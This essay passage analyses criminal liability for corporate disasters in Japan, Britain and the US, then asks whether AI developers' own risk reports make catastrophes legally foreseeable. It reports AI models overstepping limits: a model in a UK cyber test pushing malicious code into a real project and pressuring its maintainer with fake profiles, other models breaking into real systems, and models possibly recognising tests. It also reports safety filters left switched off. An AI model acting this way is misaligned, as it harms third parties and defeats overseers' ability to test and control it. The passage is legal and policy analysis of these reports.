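The Japanese draft would make a company liable for ordinary carelessness and put part of the burden of proof on it, but only if prosecutors first proved that an individual had committed a crime. British prosecutors don't have to prove any individual guilty, but they do have to prove conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness.

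Most of the companies convicted under the British Act have been small or medium-sized. The first, in February 2011, was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, a firm with a handful of employees, which was fined £385,000 after a trench collapsed on a young geologist. The director of such a small firm often plans the work himself, so the senior-management test is easy to meet. In a large company, safety decisions pass through several layers of managers, so it is harder to prove, as the test requires, that those at the top contributed substantially to the failure. Large companies therefore keep some of the advantage they had under the old law, even though the Act no longer requires a guilty individual.

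This is discouraging for the Japanese campaign, since the companies that prompted it are very large. But a law can also change how companies behave without leading to a conviction, so the number of convictions is not a complete measure of the Act's effect.

### Would JR West or TEPCO have been guilty?

No new law could apply to either disaster, because Japan's constitution forbids retroactive punishment. But the two cases are a useful test of the draft.

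In the JR West case, prosecutors would start with the driver. He died in the crash, but they could still try to prove that he had committed the offence. Kitagawa describes the driver's excessive speed as the direct cause of the accident. JR West would then have to prove that its precautions had been adequate. The campaigners think the company would be convicted if it could not.

Several criminal law scholars doubt this, including Tomomi Kawasaki and Matsumiya, whom Nishimoto cites. The courts found that the executives had not been negligent, so on this view no senior person's fault could be attributed to the company. The objection is strong if the trial would again be about ATS on a single curve. But the charges against the executives concerned only the missing ATS, and an acquittal does not prove that a company took enough care. Under the draft, JR West would also have to defend the retraining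 its drivers dreaded and a timetable that left the train no spare running time. A conviction seems quite possible, though more likely for how the company treated its drivers than for how it chose which curves to equip with ATS.

The families might find that result odd. They had harshly criticised JR West for punishing employees' mistakes, Japan Today reported, but prosecutors would first have to prove that a 23-year-old driver had committed a crime.

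The TEPCO case has no equivalent of the driver. The obvious candidates for the individual offence are the executives whom the courts acquitted. The civil engineering staff knew more about the 2008 tsunami calculation, but they had told their superiors about it and could not order a sea wall or a shutdown themselves. Without an individual offence, TEPCO would not have had to prove anything about its precautions, so the draft would almost certainly not have changed the result.

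A law like the British one would at least have allowed a court to consider all of TEPCO's handling of the forecast from 2002 to 2011. Prosecutors would still have had to show that TEPCO fell far below what one could expect of a nuclear operator, although most other institutions had not adopted the forecast either. They would also have had to prove that better management would have saved the victims, and the Tokyo High Court's findings about walls and watertight doors make that doubtful.

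Some scholars would go further than the draft and judge the organisation directly. Tomomi Kawasaki would give a company its own duty to run an adequate system for preventing violations, separate from any duty of its president. Ryosuke Higuchi objects that a court would punish the company too lightly if the lapses in that system were minor. He would add together the small contributions of several people. Kinya Takahashi, reviewing this debate, prefers a theory that combines the individual and organisational approaches.

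Nishimoto suggests that a company could be at fault even when nobody in it knew of the problem. The example comes from a joint review by the bereaved families and JR West, separate from the official investigation. The review found that the company had raised speeds, brought in new trains and revised timetables without linking these changes to its plans for automatic train stop (ATS) systems. Engineers and managers worked separately, so nobody noticed the danger.

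This idea fits the JR West case well. It would have made less difference in the TEPCO case, where staff had seen the danger and briefed Muto on it. Prosecutors would still have had to show that the forecast was strong enough to require action, whether the defendant was a person or a company.

### Who pays the fine

A company cannot be imprisoned, so the draft relies entirely on fines, which other people end up paying for. Shareholders lose money, although few of them could have influenced safety. A railway might try to recover the money from passengers, or spend less on maintenance. By 2025 more than 70 per cent of JR West's employees had joined after the crash, according to Japan Today, so a conviction after a long trial could fall largely on people who had nothing to do with the crash. The objection is even stronger for TEPCO, which the Japanese state has controlled since 2012 and which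 still owes victims compensation. A large fine would mostly move public money around, or compete with the victims' claims.

Compensation also comes out of shareholders' money, but few people think this should excuse companies from paying it. Shareholders benefit when a company saves money on safety, and they elect the directors. If fines made unsafe savings unprofitable, shareholders would have a reason to elect more careful directors. The fine would have to be large compared with the savings but small enough for the company to keep running safely, and the draft does not help judges find that amount.

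British courts can also order a convicted company to correct the failing that caused the death and to publicise its conviction. Adding the power to order corrections would improve the draft, because such an order seems closer to what the Sasago families wanted than a payment to the treasury, and it could cost passengers less.

### Punishment and accident investigation

The most serious objection to the campaign is that more punishment could make accidents harder to understand. Investigators depend on people describing their own mistakes, and people may stay silent if what they say could be used to convict them. Some safety experts therefore want to protect witnesses from prosecution.

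Victims' representatives have resisted criminal immunity. In February 2024 the lawyer Masato Takahashi, in *刑事免責制度の導入は国民（特に被害者）の理解が得られない*, told a Digital Agency working group on mobility that the public, and especially victims, would not accept it. He recalled that until the end of November 2008 victims had almost no standing in criminal cases. Courts did not even tell them the trial date, and in 1990 the Supreme Court treated any benefit they got from a prosecution as incidental. This history explains why victims would resent losing the chance of a trial, but it is not evidence that trials prevent accidents.

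The draft could put reviews like the joint one at JR West at risk. One of the relatives behind that review was Yasakazu Asano, an urban planner who pressed the company on safety for years and died in October 2026, aged 84, according to the Kobe Shimbun's *尼崎JR脱線事故の遺族、再発防止へ提言 浅野弥三一さん死去* (2026). JR West could take part knowing that nobody could prosecute the company itself for the deaths. If the draft had been law, JR West's lawyers might well have advised it not to take part.

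The campaigners can rightly reply that a company would have to disclose its precautions to escape conviction. But the company would have a reason to disclose only what helped its case, and an investigator also needs the information that doesn't.

One compromise would be to protect employees who speak to investigators while still allowing the company to be prosecuted. This would be difficult under the families' draft, because prosecutors must prove an employee's crime before they can convict the employer, and the employee's own account may be the best evidence of that crime. It would be easier under an offence like Britain's, because prosecutors could use what employees said about how the company was run without proving any of them guilty.

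## Do AI developers' own risk reports make a catastrophe foreseeable?

TEPCO kept the 2008 tsunami calculation from the government for almost three years. Leading AI developers, by contrast, publish assessments of how their own models might cause a catastrophe, and some say how likely they think one is. If a catastrophe happened, prosecutors would probably quote these assessments to show that the company's leaders had foreseen it. Under the reasoning in the TEPCO and JR West cases, however, most statements in these assessments are too general or too reassuring to prove concrete foreseeability. Accounts of specific safeguards that failed are much stronger evidence.

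### What the companies publish

In a safety framework, a developer states which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do about a model that has them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in 2024, describes levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls voluntary, also has rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them.

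Developers also publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. Developers differ in how much they conclude from these tests. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, says OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives more evidence about the risk of losing control of a model than xAI's card for Grok 4.1 does. It rates Meta's report on its Muse Spark model as notably better, because Meta combined its evidence into an overall assessment.

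Anthropic's risk reports rate the danger from its models after taking safeguards into account. In early 2026 it described the overall risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". It called the risk from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The company said its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating, but that recent incidents had made it less certain.

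Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides this judgement into eight claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

Phrases like these cover a wide range of probabilities. If "very unlikely" means a 1 per cent chance that a model is misaligned in this way, and "somewhat likely" means a 60 per cent chance that the safeguards would work, the chance of both misalignment and safeguard failure is 0.01 × 0.4, or 1 in 250. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 10,000, the same calculation gives 1 in 25,000. The chance of a catastrophe would be lower in both cases, because a misaligned model might never attempt anything catastrophic. The highest yearly figure in Muto's briefing, 1 in 10,000, lies between the two results. A court could not tell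 from the words alone whether an AI executive had read about a greater or smaller danger than Muto had.

### How reliable are the ratings?

The Tokyo High Court faulted the earthquake forecasters for explaining so little. That criticism would not apply to the 186-page August report. But most of the report's reasons support the conclusion that the risk is low, so defence lawyers would quote it as readily as prosecutors. Prosecutors would look for places where the company expressed doubt about its own assessment. The report's list of limitations says that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

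METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave an outside opinion in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk had been low in July, though only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but redacted nothing.

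Both sides could use this review in court. An executive could say that independent experts had agreed with the rating, much as Muto could say that no outside expert had ultimately objected to his plan. Prosecutors could answer that the same experts had told the company its methods might miss a greater danger. The true risk could then be higher or lower than stated, as with the earthquake forecasters' grade of C. The courts did not let the prosecution assume the worst when the risk was uncertain in this way, and they would probably not allow it in an AI case either.

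A difference between a company's public and internal statements could matter more. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary, compares two versions of Anthropic's statement about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, the company said the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The gap is small, and the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, an executive who had read the private version would have known of a doubt that the public could not see.

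METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a company misses its own early warning, a prosecutor has something more definite to argue about than whether the risk was low.

Experts disagree even more about the wider danger that people will lose control of AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences could be so severe. Disagreement of this kind helped the TEPCO executives because it was about whether the harm was at all likely.

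### General warnings, rated risks and failed safeguards

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Brinsa recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Such statements are weak evidence of concrete foreseeability, although they would look terrible in a newspaper after a disaster.

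General warnings that AI might kill everyone resemble the appointed attorneys' claim in the JR West case that a train will derail if its driver goes far over the speed limit. Such a warning applies to every developer and every powerful model, so it does not show which model to withdraw or which safeguard to repair. The only precaution it clearly supports is to stop building such models, and Justice Onuki would presumably have required a more specific warning for such a drastic precaution. These warnings would help prosecutors mainly against a defendant who claimed never to have thought about the possibility.

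A low risk rating for a specific model and a specific route to harm is closer to the 2008 tsunami calculation, in which TEPCO's engineers worked out what one kind of earthquake would do to one plant. The August report assesses specific pathways from misalignment to catastrophe for Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Both the report's ratings and the tsunami calculation depend on assumptions that experts dispute.

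The comparison is imperfect, and the differences help both prosecutors and AI executives. The tsunami calculation showed water almost 6 metres above the ground if the earthquake happened, whereas in a risk report the company usually concludes that it has the danger under control. But Muto could say that the underlying forecast came from outsiders and that his own staff distrusted it. An AI executive whose company wrote and published the assessment could hardly dismiss it as outsiders' speculation.

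A report can also analyse a danger but leave it out of its overall risk rating. Redwood Research thought Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview had analysed well how misalignment might spread between running copies of a model, but found no reference to this analysis in the later sections assessing overall risk. If misalignment spread this way and led to a disaster, prosecutors would quote the analysis, while the defence would quote the rating. The analysis seems to be better evidence of concrete foreseeability because it describes how the harm would happen.

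A test or internal check that shows a specific safeguard failing is different again, because it identifies a defect. The clearest example concerns Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors tested and rated the company's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could later find dangerous requests without searching the raw conversations.

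Until somebody noticed that the filters were off, the situation was like the Amagasaki curve. The danger would have been easy to find, but the people in charge did not know about it, and Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February report. Once an executive knew, leaving the filters off would have been much more like running the Hotel New Japan without sprinklers, because the executive would have known what was missing, where, and why the company had wanted it.

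Anthropic had a Claude model search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from the company's own teams or from people testing for misuse. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap therefore probably harmed nobody, but a developer that leaves a known gap open doesn't have much of a defence in the fact that it has caused no harm so far.

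The company also wrote that finding this gap made it think similar undiscovered problems were more likely, according to The Next Web. That admission comes very close to the unease that Fujiki thought should be enough to require light precautions. A court that insists on concrete foreseeability would not treat the admission as notice of the next safeguard failure. But it might still support a duty to look for other gaps, since checking whether filters are running is a lighter precaution than withdrawing a model.

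### The UK test as a precursor

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an incident in August 2026 that prosecutors could describe as a precursor to something worse. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

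In the worst case, the model tried to put malicious code into a real software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the project's maintainer, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office. The institute said no harm resulted.

An executive's lawyers would list the differences, as the Kobe court did with the Hokkaido freight derailment. They could fairly say that the safeguards were off, that the model was told to break into something as part of the exercise, and that nine out of 43 under those conditions is weak evidence of how often the same thing would happen in ordinary use.

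The test conditions only partly explain the behaviour in the UK test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident, and three others in which Claude models broke into real computer systems, partly to failures of operational security. It also attributes them to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards. That gives a prosecutor considerably better evidence than the freight derailment did, because JR West had no document recording that its drivers tended to forget to brake at Amagasaki.

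Later test results might not help the defence much either. Newer models behaved better when researchers repeated the exercise, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training could explain the improvement, but the models may also have become better at detecting tests, in which case the fault could reappear outside them. An executive who knew of that disagreement could not safely treat the improved results as proof that the problem was gone.

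A prosecutor would find it harder to prove that the kind of harm was foreseeable. Someone who expects a train to derail expects deaths, but someone who expects an AI model to break into a computer system expects stolen data or damaged software, and would expect deaths only if people's lives depended on that system. The 2026 incidents make further attacks on computers fairly foreseeable. A prosecutor could use them much more easily to support a charge over deaths in a hospital whose systems a model had disabled than a charge over a plague or a war, unless the executive had other information about those dangers.

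### Who acted, and who knew

Institutions reacted more strongly to the AI incidents than they had to the earthquake forecast before 2011. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026, where METR's president testified (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). OpenAI said in August that it would slow development of new models after one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The UK institute stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

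Officials and competitors reacted to things that models had done, so an executive would struggle to argue that nobody in the industry had taken the incidents seriously. They reacted much less visibly to the ratings in risk reports, such as a company's statement that a catastrophe was "very unlikely". No leading developer stopped building powerful models because of the incidents or the ratings, so a defendant charged with failing to shut everything down could still argue that the rest of the industry had also carried on.

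Prosecutors would also have to show that the information had reached the person on trial. Risk reports make this easier than it was with Katsumata, who had heard one remark about a 14-metre wave. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave one of its own models access to internal messages and had it review the August report. The model wrote that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", and that senior people had argued on both sides. Someone who took part in that argument could not claim in their defence that the subject was another department's responsibility.

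It is harder to show that Anthropic's leaders knew of specific failures. An incident in April 2026 went undetected for about three months, according to a second letter from Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. The search missed some, and Anthropic later found another incident from January. During those months, the company's leaders could have known from the system cards that its models sometimes did harmful things to complete a task, but nobody could have told them that a model had already broken into a particular system. A charge would have to specify a date, and a difference of a few weeks could determine whether the defendant knew of a specific defect or only of a general tendency.

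### American and English tests

Courts in other countries would apply different tests to the same documents. Many American states base their criminal law on the Model Penal Code, a template from 1962. Under it, manslaughter requires recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death. Disregarding the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A lesser offence, negligent homicide, covers people who should have been aware of such a risk but were not.

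A risk report would be excellent evidence that an executive was aware of a danger. If the company had also tested the model and added safeguards, though, the report would do little to show that the executive disregarded the danger. The parties would then argue about whether the remaining risk was substantial and unjustifiable.

A risk can be "substantial" without being probable. In People v. Hall (2000), a skier had raced down a slope out of control and killed another man. The lower courts dismissed the manslaughter charge because a death was not more likely than not. The Colorado Supreme Court disagreed, holding that courts should weigh both how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. Under that approach, a small chance of killing thousands of people could be substantial. Prosecutors might still fail to prove that taking the risk was unjustifiable, because a court would also consider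 the AI model's benefits and what the rest of the industry was doing.

English law is harder on the prosecution in one important respect, because a court cannot take into account what defendants would have learned by doing their duty. Gross negligence manslaughter requires that the defendant's breach of duty created a "serious and obvious risk of death", and that a reasonable person would have foreseen this at the time. In R v Rose (2017), an optometrist had failed to examine the back of a seven-year-old boy's eyes properly. A proper examination would have shown signs of a build-up of fluid on the brain, from which he died about five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction, holding that a court must consider only what she knew when she breached her duty.

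The rule prevents a negligent failure to investigate from automatically becoming manslaughter, but it also protects people who never investigate, even more clearly than the JR West rulings do. A developer that skipped a standard test could argue that no reasonable person with its limited information would have seen an obvious risk of death, while one that ran the test and published an alarming result could not. A rating of "low" would still seldom amount to an obvious risk, and the court in Rose stressed that a risk of something serious is not the same as a risk of death.

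### Would prosecutions discourage candour?

Companies might stop writing honest reports if prosecutors used them as evidence. The August report contains admissions that a cautious lawyer would delete. thezvi's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists among its subjects a run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour, and agents that had access to sensitive resources but ran without monitoring or restrictions.

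People could die if companies stopped making such disclosures, because other companies learn from them. Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to the second letter from Rep. Casar's office. The search found incidents that nobody at Anthropic had noticed. If OpenAI's lawyers had persuaded it to say nothing, Anthropic might still be missing them. This is much more direct evidence for the value of candour than a general fear that lawyers will make reports vaguer.

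It is less clear how much prosecutions would reduce disclosure, because companies already withhold a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic has given two reasons for withholding information, neither related to criminal liability. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could be useful to malicious actors.

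If courts refused to consider the reports, a company could protect its executives by publishing its worst findings. It would be absurd if an executive could gain that protection by announcing that the biological weapons filters were off and then leaving them off. And if courts considered the reports but expected nothing of companies that published no assessment, a developer that never examined its models would be the best protected.

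Maeda's answer to the same problem at JR West was to judge a company by what others in its industry would have noticed. This works better for AI developers, because several leading ones now assess catastrophic risks and publish at least some of the results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. A developer that did nothing similar would find it harder to say that nobody in the industry looks for such dangers, so the other companies' disclosures would in effect raise the standard it had to meet. Under Rose, this would help an English prosecutor much less.

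Honest reports can also protect the people who write them. An estimate written before a disaster is free of hindsight. An executive who commissioned careful tests, published the doubts and repaired the defects would have a good answer to a charge of negligence. One who hid the doubts would be in a worse position, because the TEPCO trial showed that internal emails and memos can come out anyway. So a company that follows advice to write nothing down is taking a risk, at least if its staff already know about the problem.

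A narrower protection could keep some of the benefit of candour. The US Federal Rules of Evidence do not let a party prove negligence by showing that the defendant fixed the problem after an accident, because otherwise people might hesitate to fix things. A similar rule could stop prosecutors from treating the publication of a risk report, or the repairs that followed it, as an admission of guilt. They could still use emails, test results and witnesses to prove what an executive knew before the deaths. This would not reassure an executive who knew about a serious defect and left it alone, but protecting that executive's candour probably does not justify excluding such evidence.

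## What an AI executive could be charged with failing to do

The TEPCO prosecution depended on the claim that the executives should have shut down the plant, so the courts required a warning strong enough to justify a shutdown. In 2025 the Supreme Court of Japan approved the High Court's decision, including its legal assessment, so later courts will probably take the same approach. If prosecutors charged an AI executive under Article 211, the precaution they accused the executive of failing to take would largely determine how much the executive needed to have foreseen.

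### Precautions from light to heavy

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a model can do several things about it. The easiest is to report the test result to the government or to the people at risk. Adding a safeguard that competitors already use, such as a filter that blocks certain requests, takes engineers' time and annoys some customers. Restricting access to vetted users loses more revenue, and not releasing the model loses all the revenue it would have earned. Halting development could ruin the company.

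The ranking is only approximate, because a filter that refuses many harmless requests could burden users more than a month's delay would. But on Justice Onuki's sliding scale, a single alarming test might be enough to require a report or a filter. To justify a duty to halt development, prosecutors would need evidence that no lighter measure could have made the company's models safe enough.

### One release, three possible charges

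Suppose a developer tests a new model in March and finds that it can break into hospital computer networks with little human help. Two competitors have models with the same ability and use filters that block requests for such attacks. The chief executive reads the test result but approves the release in April without a filter, which would take engineers another six weeks. The engineers then move to other work and never finish the filter. In September a criminal gang uses the model to disable several Japanese hospitals, and 60 patients die.

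Prosecutors would probably lose if they charged the executive with failing to halt development. The test revealed a danger in one model without a filter, which is no reason to stop work on every model. The executive could also point out that both competitors had carried on, much as TEPCO's executives could point to Tohoku Electric. Prosecutors could easily identify who could have ordered a halt, but they would have to show that a halt would have saved the patients. A court might doubt that if the gang could have used another model that anyone can download.

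Prosecutors could instead argue that the executive should have withheld this one release. That argument fits the evidence better, but because the attack came in September, a six-week delay would have helped only if the engineers had used it to finish the filter.

Stopping a release may also be a lighter burden than stopping a power station. TEPCO had a legal duty to supply electricity, but an AI developer normally has no duty to supply a new model, and customers can usually keep using the old one. Developers would dispute the comparison, perhaps by arguing that the model might have sped up medical research or that hospitals could have used it to find and repair the weaknesses the gang exploited. Those benefits count, but a six-week delay would only postpone them. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already depended on would be a heavier burden, closer to the TEPCO case.

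The charge of failing to add the filter is much stronger. The test identified the ability, the likely target and the missing protection, and anyone can see that patients may die when a hospital loses its computers. The filter needed only six weeks of work, and two competitors had shown that it was practical.

Industry practice, which helped JR West's executives, would count against this executive. An essay in Noema describes American negligence law similarly, saying that AI developers are liable only if they leave out a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on culpability for AI systems, compares safety logs and risk assessments to the radios that could have warned tugboat operators of bad weather, and argues that a company with such information must act on it even if its competitors do not. The courts in the JR West case gave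 industry practice more weight.

American cases suggest that evidence of a known defect may not be enough for a conviction. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, describes how Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives had known about the flaw and left it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller after her two dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents. An executive whose model had already attacked real computers would be closer to Knoller's position than one who had seen only a single test.

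Prosecutors would find it hardest to prove that the filter would have stopped this gang. Suppose it blocks 90 per cent of such requests and the gang needs only one answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. If the developer also closes an account after three blocked requests, the chance for each account falls to 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 per cent, although the gang could open more accounts. An attack that needs many different answers would be easier to stop. So a charge based only on the filter might leave reasonable doubt, and prosecutors would do better to add the failure to close suspicious accounts.

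Prosecutors would have one advantage over the appointed attorneys in the TEPCO case. Nobody could test the 2011 tsunami against a wall that TEPCO had never built. But if the developer kept records of the gang's requests, an expert could run them through a competitor's filter and see which ones it blocked. The test would not show how the gang would have reworded the blocked requests.

The chief executive read the test result and approved the release, so responsibility is fairly clear. It would be less clear in a larger company, where a deputy might have approved the release after reading a summary that left the test out. American law is stricter about some regulatory offences. Slabe (2026) notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that the US Supreme Court has upheld convictions of senior officers without requiring proof that they knew what their employees did. Officers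 could defend themselves by showing that they had been powerless to prevent the offence.

Failing to report the test result would be the easiest charge to prove on foreseeability and the hardest on causation, because somebody else would have had to act on the report. Justice Kusano's theory about TEPCO also depended on somebody else acting, but Kusano could point to a minister with the power to stop the reactors. The American states that now require AI incident reports have not given the agencies receiving those reports a comparable power over models. Telling the hospitals which weaknesses to repair might have done more good. Prosecutors would also have to show that the executive was personally responsible for passing the result on.

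### Harm through a user's crime

This case differs from a tsunami or a train driver's mistake because a gang played a part in the deaths. To convict the executive as an accomplice, American prosecutors would have to prove that the executive intended to further the crime. According to Just Security, knowing about misuse and doing nothing is generally not enough. In 2014 prosecutors charged FedEx with continuing to ship drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but they dropped the case four days into the trial. They convicted officers of Backpage, a website whose staff edited advertisements for prostitution and coached advertisers on how to get past its moderators. A developer that offers criminals the same model as everyone else looks more like FedEx than Backpage.

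Negligence offences don't depend on intention, because they concern the executive's own carelessness. The defence would still argue that the gang's free decision caused the deaths. That argument seems weak when the missing safeguard was meant to stop that crime, since the executive could hardly claim that nobody expected criminals to misuse the model. It would be much stronger if the gang had spent months defeating a good filter.

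Krook (2026) also objects, in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, that the common law rarely punishes people for failing to act. It makes an exception for someone who could have controlled the person committing the crime, such as a passenger beside a dangerous driver. Krook doubts that a developer is in the passenger's position when a user instructs a model. But a developer that runs the model on its own computers can monitor requests and close accounts, so it has far more control than one that lets anyone download the model. Prosecutors could also argue that releasing an unfiltered model is an act, not a failure to act.

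Sometimes no user intends a crime. AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision, and Krook thinks a developer is very unlikely to be liable when many agents interact, because it is so hard to foresee what they will do together. Krook examines five scenarios with four possible defendants each and finds clear liability in only one of the 20 combinations, that of a user who deliberately tells an agent to commit a crime. When agents cause harm on their own, no criminal's act comes between the developer's conduct and the harm, so causation may be simpler to prove even though foreseeability is harder.

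### Do the new state laws create specific duties?

No rule required ATS on curves, which helped JR West's executives. Three American states now have laws on the most powerful AI models: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's RAISE Act as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

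| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
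| Main maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Criminal penalty | None | None | None |

A "critical safety incident" nearly always involves actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. The March test in the invented case would not qualify. The hospital attack might not qualify either, although it killed more than 50 people, the threshold in the laws. The laws cover a cyberattack only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the gang may have directed this one closely.

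The same gap has already appeared in a real case, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents running on OpenAI's models took part. Slabe cites Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. This rule might have made the March test public, but it would not have required the company to add the filter.

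The duty most useful to prosecutors is probably the duty to follow the company's own published safety framework. If the developer had promised not to release such a model without a filter, the release would have broken a specific rule. The Kazu I case is similar, because the boat company had itself filed the wind and wave limits that Katsurada ignored. But those limits were numbers, and other local operators had the same ones. AI developers largely choose their own thresholds, so a careful developer could have more rules to break than a careless one. Developers also have up to 30 days to publish a change to their framework.

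Illinois partly fixes this. Auditors independent of the company will check whether a large developer has followed its framework, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. They must also assess how the company makes senior staff responsible for this work, which could help prosecutors identify the right person to charge.

The penalties fall on companies and are small for firms of this size. New York originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Japan's AI Promotion Act has no criminal penalties either. However, the three state laws leave duties under other laws in place, so prosecutors could still cite a violation as evidence of carelessness in a homicide case. New York's law also still lets a large developer argue that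 someone else was responsible for the harm.

Some lawmakers want to reduce liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would protect developers that publish safety documents from liability for critical harms caused by negligence, but not for those caused intentionally or recklessly.

### Punishing the danger before anyone dies

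Lawmakers could also make dangerous conduct a crime in itself. Japan's Fire Service Act already punishes negligent leaks of hazardous materials that create a danger of fire. US federal law makes it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and Slabe notes that this failure was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. A similar AI offence might punish an executive who knowingly releases a model without a legally required safeguard, or who lies to a regulator about a test.

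Such an offence would avoid the worst difficulties in the invented case. Prosecutors would not have to prove what the gang would have done if the filter had been working. Judges would not know about any deaths, so hindsight could not distort their view of the risk. A court could also act in April, while the patients were still alive.

Waiting for harm is an especially bad policy when the harm could be more than any company could pay for. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and warns that someone might use an AI system to spread an even more destructive virus.

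Most recent proposals still require harm. Slabe would convict a company whose AI system caused harm above a set level, unless the company proved it had taken reasonable precautions. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit, has drafted a state law that would make developers civilly liable for all catastrophic harm from their models, without proof of fault. Krook comes closer to punishing danger itself. Krook's proposals include strict-liability offences for developers, covering systemic risks as well as public harm, and an offence for users who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards.

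### Objections to criminal charges

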